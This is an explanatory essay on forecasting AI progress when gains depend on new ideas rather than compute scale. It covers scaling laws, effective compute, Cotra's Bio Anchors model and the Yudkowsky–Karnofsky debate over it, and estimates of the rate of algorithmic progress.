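# Forecasting AI Progress When Gains Depend on New Ideas Rather Than Scale

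## What does it mean for AI progress to depend on ideas rather than scale?

Many forecasts of when and how AI systems will reach some level of ability extend a trend in computing power. Developers have used more of it for each generation of models, and the models have improved fairly regularly, so a forecaster can estimate the year in which the trend will cross a chosen threshold. Some researchers expect the next large gains to depend instead on ideas that nobody has yet had or shown to work. On this view, growth in computing power is a weaker guide to future progress, because a company can't schedule a discovery the way it schedules chip purchases.

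The disagreement affects practical decisions. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, need to estimate how long they have before those systems become dangerous. Governments and companies plan around the same estimates.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the function gives useful outputs. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

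The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces. The next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm uses the score to make the steps behind good answers more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants in this stage.

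Developers judge pretraining by its *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over every token in a test text. Some authors call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

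Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning (RL) adds to a model. OpenAI's loss figure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet its models improved. The newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase credits nearly all of that improvement to the stages after pretraining (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, size and data. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020. They found, in the summary that the podcast CoRecursive gives, that loss falls as a power law in all three. For compute alone, a power law can be as simple as this:

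$$L(C) = 2 \times (C / 10^{22})^{-0.1}$$

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. The constants are invented for illustration. Developers fit theirs to the results of many smaller training runs, and usually add a fixed floor to the loss because no model can predict text perfectly. The loss is 2.00 at 10²² FLOP, 1.59 at 10²³, 1.26 at 10²⁴ and 1.00 at 10²⁵. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 21 per cent, whatever the starting point. Halving the loss takes roughly a thousand times as much compute (2¹⁰, or 1,024).

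### What an idea does to the curve

An *idea* here is a new method, architecture or training recipe that gives more capability from the same compute. Suppose a better way to select training text lets a run of 10²³ FLOP reach a loss that would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP with the old method. The idea's *compute-equivalent gain* is 4, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match its benefit. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain, in this case 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also calculates it this way. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The name is slightly misleading because better data contributes to it as well as better algorithms.

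If the gain is 4 at every scale, the idea shifts the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. Other ideas tilt the curve. For example, if a new architecture changes the exponent in the formula from 0.1 to 0.12, its compute-equivalent gain is (C / 10²²) raised to the power 0.2, which grows with C.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, idea that shifts the curve | Loss, idea that tilts the curve | Gain from the tilt |
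|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.52 | 2.19 | 2.64 | 0.6 |
| 10²² | 2.00 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 10²³ | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 4.0 |

The new architecture is worse than the old one at 10²¹ FLOP, matches the fourfold shift by 10²⁵, and would have a gain of 10 at 10²⁷. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes many real ideas as *scale-dependent* in this way, with a benefit that is small or even negative in small runs and grows in large ones. Epoch AI cites a measured case in which the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, had a gain over the older LSTM design of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶.

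When an idea's value depends on scale, it is hard to separate the gains due to ideas from the gains due to scale. A laboratory that tests only small models may discard an idea that would work well in larger ones. And some of the progress that seems to come from a series of new ideas may come from one old idea that becomes more valuable as training runs grow.

Compute-equivalent gain can also overstate or understate an idea's contribution to progress. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a large factor. But as Epoch AI notes, it only makes it easier to reach a level that some bigger model has already reached, and does not improve the biggest models. The metric understates ideas that make larger runs possible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue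 that this was the main contribution of changes to model design between 2019 and 2025. Without them, large runs became unstable, ran out of memory or became extremely slow. An efficiency factor measured on small models, where the old method still runs well, misses most of that benefit.

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever drew the best-known contrast between ideas and scale in November 2025. He co-wrote AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current era of deep learning. He later co-founded OpenAI, then left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research after that. He said the dates were approximate.

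According to Sutskever, researchers in the first of these periods tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave everyone the same recipe of putting more compute and data into a bigger network. Companies followed it so uniformly that there were soon, he said, more companies than ideas. He expected this to change because the supply of pretraining text is finite and because compute is now so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming everything. In his view, current models lack the human ability to generalise, which is to learn a skill from little experience and apply it reliably elsewhere. Asked when a system would learn as well as a person and go on to become superhuman, he answered 5 to 20 years, which means between 2030 and 2045.

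The boundaries between these ages are not sharp. Patel pointed out that the compute used for experiments and leading systems kept growing after AlexNet, during the supposed age of research. New ideas also appeared in the scaling years, including the use of RL to train models that reason at length before they answer. Sutskever himself was unsure whether to call the growth of RL "scaling" or a search for better uses of compute.

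Sutskever still thinks ideas need scale. AlexNet took two graphics chips and the transformer at most 64, so a laboratory can demonstrate an idea with little compute, but the best version of a system still benefits from far more. In July 2026 SSI agreed a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia for ten times its previous compute. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Because his company raises billions of dollars on the strength of this reading of history, there is good reason to check it against data.

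### Why a company can budget for scale

Under the formula above, a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 1.00. If one chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round figures, again for illustration), the run takes about 5.6 million chip-hours and costs about $11 million. Ten thousand chips finish it in a little over three weeks. Managers can order the chips, secure the power and set a date. Kaplan notes that researchers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Sutskever called the pretraining recipe a "very low-risk way" for companies to invest.

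However, the plan covers only loss, which is much more loosely linked to particular abilities. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale (reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase).

A research director can also budget for a search for ideas, by deciding how many people to hire and how much compute to set aside for experiments. _AGI, ASI, A*I_ (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describing a split of effort in which half went to scaling. But no fitted curve relates research spending to the size or date of a discovery. A team may find what it needs in a month, or spend ten years on an approach that fails. It may also find a method that works in small tests, and learn that the method disappoints at large scale only after paying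 for a large run.

AI progress is easier to forecast when it comes from many small ideas than when most of it depends on a few large ones. Hundreds of modest improvements from many laboratories can add up to a steady annual rate, even if no one can predict the individual improvements. Similarly, an insurer can predict a year's claims quite well without knowing which houses will burn down.

### Three claims about the end of scaling

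People who say that scaling is over may mean that larger runs no longer lower the loss as the scaling law predicts. In the example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have a loss of, say, 1.15 instead of the 1.00 given by the formula. A developer can test this by training a bigger model with the same recipe. A chart of loss by date is weaker evidence, because a flat stretch may mean only that a company spent its compute on something else, and a steep one may result as much from ideas as from scale. Still, a general halt in pretraining is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss in those figures has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

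Or they may accept that scaling works but deny that it will reach a particular goal. The obstacle could be cost. At the illustrative prices above, lowering the loss from 1.00 to 0.50 takes a run costing about $11 billion, and lowering it from 0.50 to 0.25 takes one costing about $11 trillion, even though the scaling law holds perfectly. The goal could also require something a lower loss does not bring, such as the ability to learn a new trade from a few weeks of practice.

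Sutskever's argument is of this kind. He told Patel that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out", and many took him to mean that scaling had failed. Within days he corrected them on X. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Such a claim means little unless the speaker names the goal. Methods that never produce a human-like learner might still automate a great deal of paid work, and Sutskever himself expected companies that stall in his sense to earn enormous revenue.

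The most modest claim is that a dollar spent on finding ideas now buys more progress than a dollar spent on compute. This can be true even if scaling still works. An idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 4 spares a developer from quadrupling a training run, which is worth $33 million if the run costs $11 million and $33 billion if it costs $11 billion. Ideas therefore become more valuable as training runs grow, so even a company that fully believes in scaling has a reason to put more money into research. The comparison can also favour compute, since scale-dependent ideas help only developers who keep building larger models.

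Extrapolating compute trends is least reliable if larger training runs stop producing gains, because the trend then no longer tracks anything of interest. If scaling still produces gains but can't reach a particular goal, the trend remains a fair guide to progress short of that goal but can't predict when the goal will be reached. If new ideas produce more progress than scaling does for the same resources, effective compute grows faster than training compute, so a forecast based on training compute alone will be too late.

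### Date, speed, abruptness and notice

Forecasters who agree about all of this can still misunderstand each other because they are estimating different quantities. The *date* is when AI reaches a stated capability. *Speed* is the rate of improvement around that time. *Abruptness* describes whether the gains come in small steps or in a *discontinuity*, a single jump worth many years of progress at the previous rate. *Notice*, or warning time, is the time between the first recognisable sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival.

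If AI first matches the best human scientists in 2036, models may have improved by a similar amount every year, or they may have improved slowly until 2035, when somebody found a better way to train them. A forecast of "2036" would be correct in either case, but it would be of little help to anyone who has to decide how much safety work must be ready in advance.

Even a forecast of only the date loses a lot when it is reduced to one number. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040. But Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued the other side, puts that chance above 50 per cent. Someone who hears only Erdil's median would plan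 for fourteen years of preparation and miss the one-in-five chance of having little more than two.

The abruptness of progress also doesn't determine how much warning people get. A sudden jump can come with years of warning if its inventors publish the idea long before anyone has enough compute to use it, while steady progress can come with almost none if it happens inside one secretive company. When SSI announced its deal with Nvidia, it had published no notable models or papers, and Sutskever had declined to describe his main ideas to Patel, saying that researchers no longer discuss all such ideas freely. Sutskever expects that when a company releases a human-like learner, its rivals will know that "something different is possible" but not how it works. For people outside the company, the release may be the first sign of the advance.

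## How do forecasts from compute trends work, and how have they fared?

To forecast a date from compute trends, a researcher estimates how much compute an ability requires and how fast the supply is growing, then finds the year supply will meet the requirement. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, or Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined her target as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, or more exactly, software that would make economic growth ten times faster. An economy that now doubles about every 25 years would then double every two and a half.

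### The compute requirement

Nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would need, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Her main method multiplies three quantities. The first is how much computation the model performs per second of thought, which she based on estimates for the brain. The second is how many training examples a network of that size needs, which she took from scaling laws. Yudkowsky's critique of the method, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), gives her figures as about 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ examples.

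The third quantity is the length of each example, which Cotra called the *horizon*. It is the time a model has to act before the training process can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while learning to plan a research project might take hours or months per attempt. With a horizon of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, the requirement is:

$$10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second} \times 10^{3}\ \text{seconds per example} \times 10^{13}\ \text{examples} = 10^{32}\ \text{FLOP}$$

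Cotra used several horizons and added other anchors. The lowest was the computation that one brain performs while a person grows up, and the highest was the computation performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, which produced a probability distribution over the computation required, and therefore over the date.

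### The year in which supply meets the requirement

The compute available for one training run depends on how much a developer will spend and how much compute a dollar buys. Suppose that in 2020 the largest project spends $10 million and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, which was Cotra's starting price. The project can then buy 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that each year spending grows by 40 per cent, compute per dollar grows by 30 per cent, and new ideas let developers do 30 per cent more with the same compute. These rates are rounded for illustration, but the last two are close to Cotra's.

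| Year | Spending on largest run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier from ideas | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2030 | $289 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | $8.4 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 190 | 3.0 × 10³¹ |
| 2042 | $16 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 321 | 1.7 × 10³² |

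Effective compute passes 10³² FLOP in 2041. The same answer comes from a formula. The three rates multiply to 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.3, or about 2.4 a year, and supply has to grow by a factor of 10⁸:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{requirement} / \text{present supply})}{\log(\text{annual growth})} = \frac{8}{0.374} \approx 21$$

Under this formula, the forecast depends surprisingly little on the brain estimate, the strangest part of the method. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only 2.7 years. An error in a growth rate matters more because it compounds. The date moves from 2041 to 2050 if ideas contribute nothing, and to 2030 if they triple the value of compute every year.

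### Ideas as an annual multiplier

In this kind of model, algorithmic progress is a smooth trend, like the falling price of chips. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, equivalent to about 30 per cent more effective compute each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces her reasoning. Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's 2012 performance, a halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at that benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

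A constant multiplier implies that new ideas only reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so present methods could already deliver any ability that a future method will, given enough compute. The multiplier also grows by the same proportion every year, regardless of how many researchers are looking for ideas or what they find.

Cotra distinguished incremental progress from breakthroughs that make an impossibly expensive task feasible. Her growth rate covers only incremental progress. She dealt with breakthroughs by assuming an 80 per cent chance that 2020 methods would produce a transformative model if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount.

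### Forecasts without the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu set out in 2023, derives the compute requirement from scaling laws. It starts from the idea that if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can probably do the intellectual work behind them. The lower a model's loss, the more text a judge needs to identify its writing. The gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could reach measures how much evidence each token gives the judge. An ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100). If the gap is 0.001, that takes about 4,600 tokens, roughly the length of a short paper.

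A scaling law then converts the gap into compute. Suppose the gap is 0.1 at 10²⁴ FLOP and shrinks tenfold with each millionfold increase in compute. The model's text then escapes detection for 46 tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP, 460 at 10³⁰ and 4,600 at 10³⁶. Human judges are less observant than ideal ones, and if they need ten times as much text, 10³⁰ FLOP is enough for the short paper. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, since developers may find a method that needs less compute. The estimate's weak point is the lowest possible loss, which researchers can't observe and have to estimate by fitting a curve. An error of 0.01 in that loss is ten times as large as the gap that matters here. Projecting the supply of compute still requires assumptions about spending, prices and ideas, as in Bio Anchors.

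Other forecasters extend trends in what AI agents can do, without estimating a compute requirement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests agents on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. This differs from Cotra's horizon, which is a property of training examples. Forecasters plot the time horizon of each leading model by release date and extend the line. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) does this for an 80 per cent success rate. If the horizon doubles every 170 days, agents reach month-long tasks in about four years, or 2029. That is 8.6 doublings, a factor of nearly 400, which implies a starting horizon of about 26 minutes.

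Extending the line requires no assumptions about brains or hardware, but the line combines the effects of everything that has improved the agents. Compute and ideas both contributed to the past trend, so extending it assumes that together they will keep producing gains at the same rate. Redwood Research was not very confident in a four-year extrapolation, partly because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end of it. The forecaster also has to decide which horizon matters, which requires a judgement about the work that can't be read from the trend. One such judgement was that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at a horizon of a month. Some forecasters combine the two approaches. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used time horizons to set the effective compute that an automated coder would require.

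### Cotra's forecast and its revisions

*Biological Anchors* (2022) summarises the Bio Anchors forecast as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Cotra's personal median was close to the model's, at about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent.

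Most of her reasons concerned the compute requirement. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could then develop the remaining capabilities. If human researchers would need ten years to learn how to train an AI scientist, and AI developers made the field ten times faster, the wait would fall to one year. She also thought such a system might need less training on long tasks, which would lower the requirement further. Her 2020 figure for compute per dollar had also been nearly ten times too low, a difference of about two and a half years in the example above.

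Comments on the 2022 update exposed a problem with how the method handles discoveries. That year, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers had been training their models on too little data, and that the same compute would go further in smaller models with more text. This discovery made training more efficient, so it should have brought the forecast date forward, but it raised the method's estimate of the compute required. Cotra's model bases the size of the network on the brain and then uses a scaling law to calculate how much data a network of that size needs, and under the new law it needed more. One commenter found it odd that learning to scale models more efficiently should lengthen a forecast.

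By 2026, forecasters could check the growth rates against data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She did not model the increasing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she forecast at 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's data show about 200 per cent. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute, that made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year.

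The essay attributes the error to the choice of benchmark. Matching AlexNet was easy by the later 2010s, and progress on easy tasks is much slower than at the frontier. But Cotra's downward adjustment mattered about as much. In the example above, her rate of 30 per cent gives 2041, the rate of about 70 per cent that Hernandez and Brown measured gives 2036, and Epoch AI's rate gives 2030.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in which AI systems speed up AI research before they can automate all of it. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) reran that model with newer inputs. Crox put growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, where Davidson had assumed 2.5-fold, and the predicted date for full economic automation moved from 2040 to 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses this result to argue that Cotra's method would have been impressively accurate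 with one or two better numbers.

In Crox's account, the faster growth alone moves the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes mainly from a new estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research and development, which *Takeoff speeds update* describes as hard to ground empirically. The retrospective judges Cotra's date too late because other forecasters now expect AI sooner, and the corrected model is right in the sense that it agrees with them. Neither the 2052 forecast nor the 2030 one can be tested against events yet, because 2030 hasn't arrived and the world economy hasn't begun to double every two and a half years.

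Using a single value for algorithmic progress also made the forecast overconfident. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who objected that Cotra should have used a distribution that changed over time. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that better inputs would not fix forecasts based on compute trends. His essay begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected strong AI to follow. The hardware forecast was accurate to within about two years, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive because nobody knew how to build it.

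According to Yudkowsky, the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of available computing power but nothing comparable for the other two. The brain's computing power doesn't fill the gap, because it shows only how much evolution needed, and evolution's methods are quite unlike an engineer's. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive in the year computers can run on 20 watts.

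Cotra's model already assumed that compute requirements fall over time, and Yudkowsky criticized that assumption by applying it to the past. If methods double in efficiency every two to three years, they improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. A programmer with only 2006 techniques should then be able to reproduce any feat of 2021 with fifty times the compute, and to reach professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute AlphaGo used. He thought this plainly false. In 2006 researchers did not know how to train deep networks well, and a larger budget helped them little. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. Its designers had no standard way to get a better result by putting the same effort into one bigger model.

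The faster rate that Epoch AI measured makes this test easier to pass but doesn't answer the objection. At a threefold gain each year, ten years of progress are equivalent to about 59,000 times more compute, and it is less obvious that 2006 methods would still fail at Go with that much. But if a method stops improving as it is scaled up, no amount of extra compute is enough, and the idea that replaces it has no finite compute-equivalent gain.

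Yudkowsky made two predictions from this. He thought researchers would probably find something much better than the methods of 2020 well before 2050, because they had three decades and strong reasons to look, so he considered Cotra's dates too late. He also suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving soon after GPT-3, at roughly the level one might expect of a GPT-4.

### Karnofsky's reply

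Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism missed the purpose of the model. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI in the way the calculation describes, and that a breakthrough could bring it much sooner. He used the calculation to set limits on reasonable estimates of when it would arrive. He argued that by 2060 developers would be able to afford the largest training runs that almost anyone could argue were necessary and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems, so it would be at least mildly surprising if they had not succeeded. He put the chance of transformative AI at about 10 per cent or more by 2036, 50 per cent by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

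*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) points out that Cotra's report discusses paths to transformative AI other than the one it models. Cotra argues that by the time one path is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. New ideas strengthen this argument if they make AI cheaper. Cotra also warns that her model will probably overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when data or testing may hold developers back, and underestimate it in the long term, when they may have found an entirely different method.

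The disagreement, then, is about whether the known path leads to the goal. The path's cost limits how long people should expect to wait only if it does, because cheap compute alone does not guarantee success, as Moravec found. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT design would probably work, given decades of further innovation. He also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040. Deep learning had supplied most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier paradigms had come and gone more often because they were making less progress.

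Yudkowsky anticipated part of this reply and conceded that he could not consistently claim both that the model gave no information about the date and that it showed its own date was too late. He settled on saying that the method was nearly uninformative, and that he separately expected AI sooner.

### How each side's claims have held up

Yudkowsky's guess about GPT has done badly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no paradigm shift of the kind he described has occurred. The guess can't be strictly tested because developers kept adding new ideas to the GPT design as they scaled it. One was mixture-of-experts, now used in many leading models, which splits a network into parts and uses only some of them for each token. Yudkowsky had given it as an example of the sort of improvement that could upset Cotra's numbers, although he didn't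 expect it to succeed.

The same improvements make it hard to decide whether Yudkowsky was wrong about paradigms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a bend in the time-horizon trend that was too small to count as a new paradigm. But Yudkowsky had written that even a relatively small shift within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs faster than she assumed. Measured costs did fall much faster than that, so his objection holds in that form, although the gains Epoch AI recorded look more like a steep trend than a few sudden leaps.

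He was also right that Cotra's dates would soon look too late, but her defenders explain this differently. In December 2025 he renewed his criticism in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), arguing that Open Philanthropy had let a badly founded 30-year median guide its funding. One respondent, a researcher whose lab Open Philanthropy had funded, said compute-based forecasting was bad but better than every other method. The researcher thought the original date was too late mainly because Cotra left out the help that AI would give to AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rejects that explanation because such help had barely begun to have effects.

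Both explanations are partly right. AI assistance was still slight between 2020 and 2025, so it can't account for most of the rapid growth in effective compute in those years. But a forecast date also depends on what happens in later years, and Davidson's version of the model, which includes AI assistance, puts the median at 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's. That is a bigger change than the five or six years Crox gained from faster growth rates.

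Karnofsky's argument has held up better as a reason to expect transformative AI by 2060 than as a reason to doubt it will come much sooner. Nothing since 2021 has made the 2060 date look less likely. But Karnofsky also wrote that he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50 per cent, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm within 15 years. Many forecasters now put the chance above 50 per cent, and they came to that view without a new paradigm. An estimate of the compute a known method needs can show that AI is unlikely to arrive later than some date, but not that it is unlikely to arrive much earlier, because that depends on how quickly people find methods that need less compute.

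Even the late limit depends on Cotra's 80 per cent chance that scaled-up 2020 methods would be enough. She wrote in 2022 that two more years of successful scaling had modestly increased her confidence, and the years since give further reason to raise it. Someone who agrees with Sutskever that current methods lack something important would choose a much lower probability for a human-like learner, and the compute trend does not help them choose it.

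## How much of past AI progress came from new ideas?

Cotra's largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, and researchers still disagree about what it has been. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI found that the error bars on published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. At the low end, almost all progress would have come from compute. At the high end, a result that cost $100 million in training one year would cost about $330,000 the next.

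### Ideas as the part that compute doesn't explain

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers borrow a method that economists use for productivity. Economists measure how much an economy's output has grown, estimate how much of the growth came from extra capital and labour, and call the remainder productivity growth. The remainder is known as the Solow residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the equivalent for AI. If capability C rises in proportion to training compute T when methods stand still, then

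$$C = A \times T$$

and researchers find A, the quality of the methods, by dividing C by T.

The illustrative scaling law used earlier shows how this works for loss. Suppose a 2020 model trained with 10²³ FLOP has a loss of 1.59, as the law predicts, and a 2023 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a loss of 1.10. The extra compute alone would have reduced the loss to 1.26. Reaching 1.10 with the 2020 methods would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the 2023 model used, so better methods made training four times as efficient over the three years, a gain of about 59 per cent a year.

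In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold gain each year. Between 2014 and 2023 this gain compounds to about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a millionfold.

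The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and his co-authors pointed out that they saw no gain of even 10,000 in their data. They also couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms and better training text, since either one lets a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

### Why the estimates range so widely

An estimate of progress from better methods that is calculated as a residual includes any error in the estimated effect of compute. In the example above, the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.1, a value researchers have to estimate. If they used 0.05 instead, they would conclude that effective compute had grown 1,600-fold between the two models. Since training compute grew tenfold, they would credit better methods with a factor of 160 instead of 4.

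Real estimates show the same sensitivity. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability. They measured the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama family, because a generation shares one training recipe. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress was sixfold a year, but it fell to fourfold when they measured the effect of compute with Llama 2 alone and rose to twentyfold with Llama 3.1 alone.

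The data may also mislead researchers about the effect of compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that laboratories choose the size of a training run after seeing how good their methods are. Suppose one company's methods are so good that it can release the leading model after a modest run, while a rival with weaker methods compensates with a huge one. In the data, the extra compute seems to have had little effect. A statistician who doesn't know how good each company's methods were will underestimate the effect of compute and attribute too much progress to the passage of time, which is used as a proxy for ideas. The bias reverses if the companies with the best methods also train on the most data.

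Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year, and the standard method estimated 93 per cent in one and 16.5 per cent in the other. He also compared the exponent for how quickly loss falls as data grows, which was about 0.37 in controlled experiments and 0.04 in the 2024 study. As a first pass, he suggested that the study therefore overstated progress about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, the threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13 per cent. Whitfill warned that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. Epoch AI's review, whose author Anson Ho also led that study, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

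Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and plot how the compute used falls over time, without using a statistical model. When there are few models to plot, a single pair can produce absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The result also depends on the level chosen. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time for compute of 7.7 months for models that classify 60 per cent of images correctly, and 0.67 months for models that reach 88 per cent.

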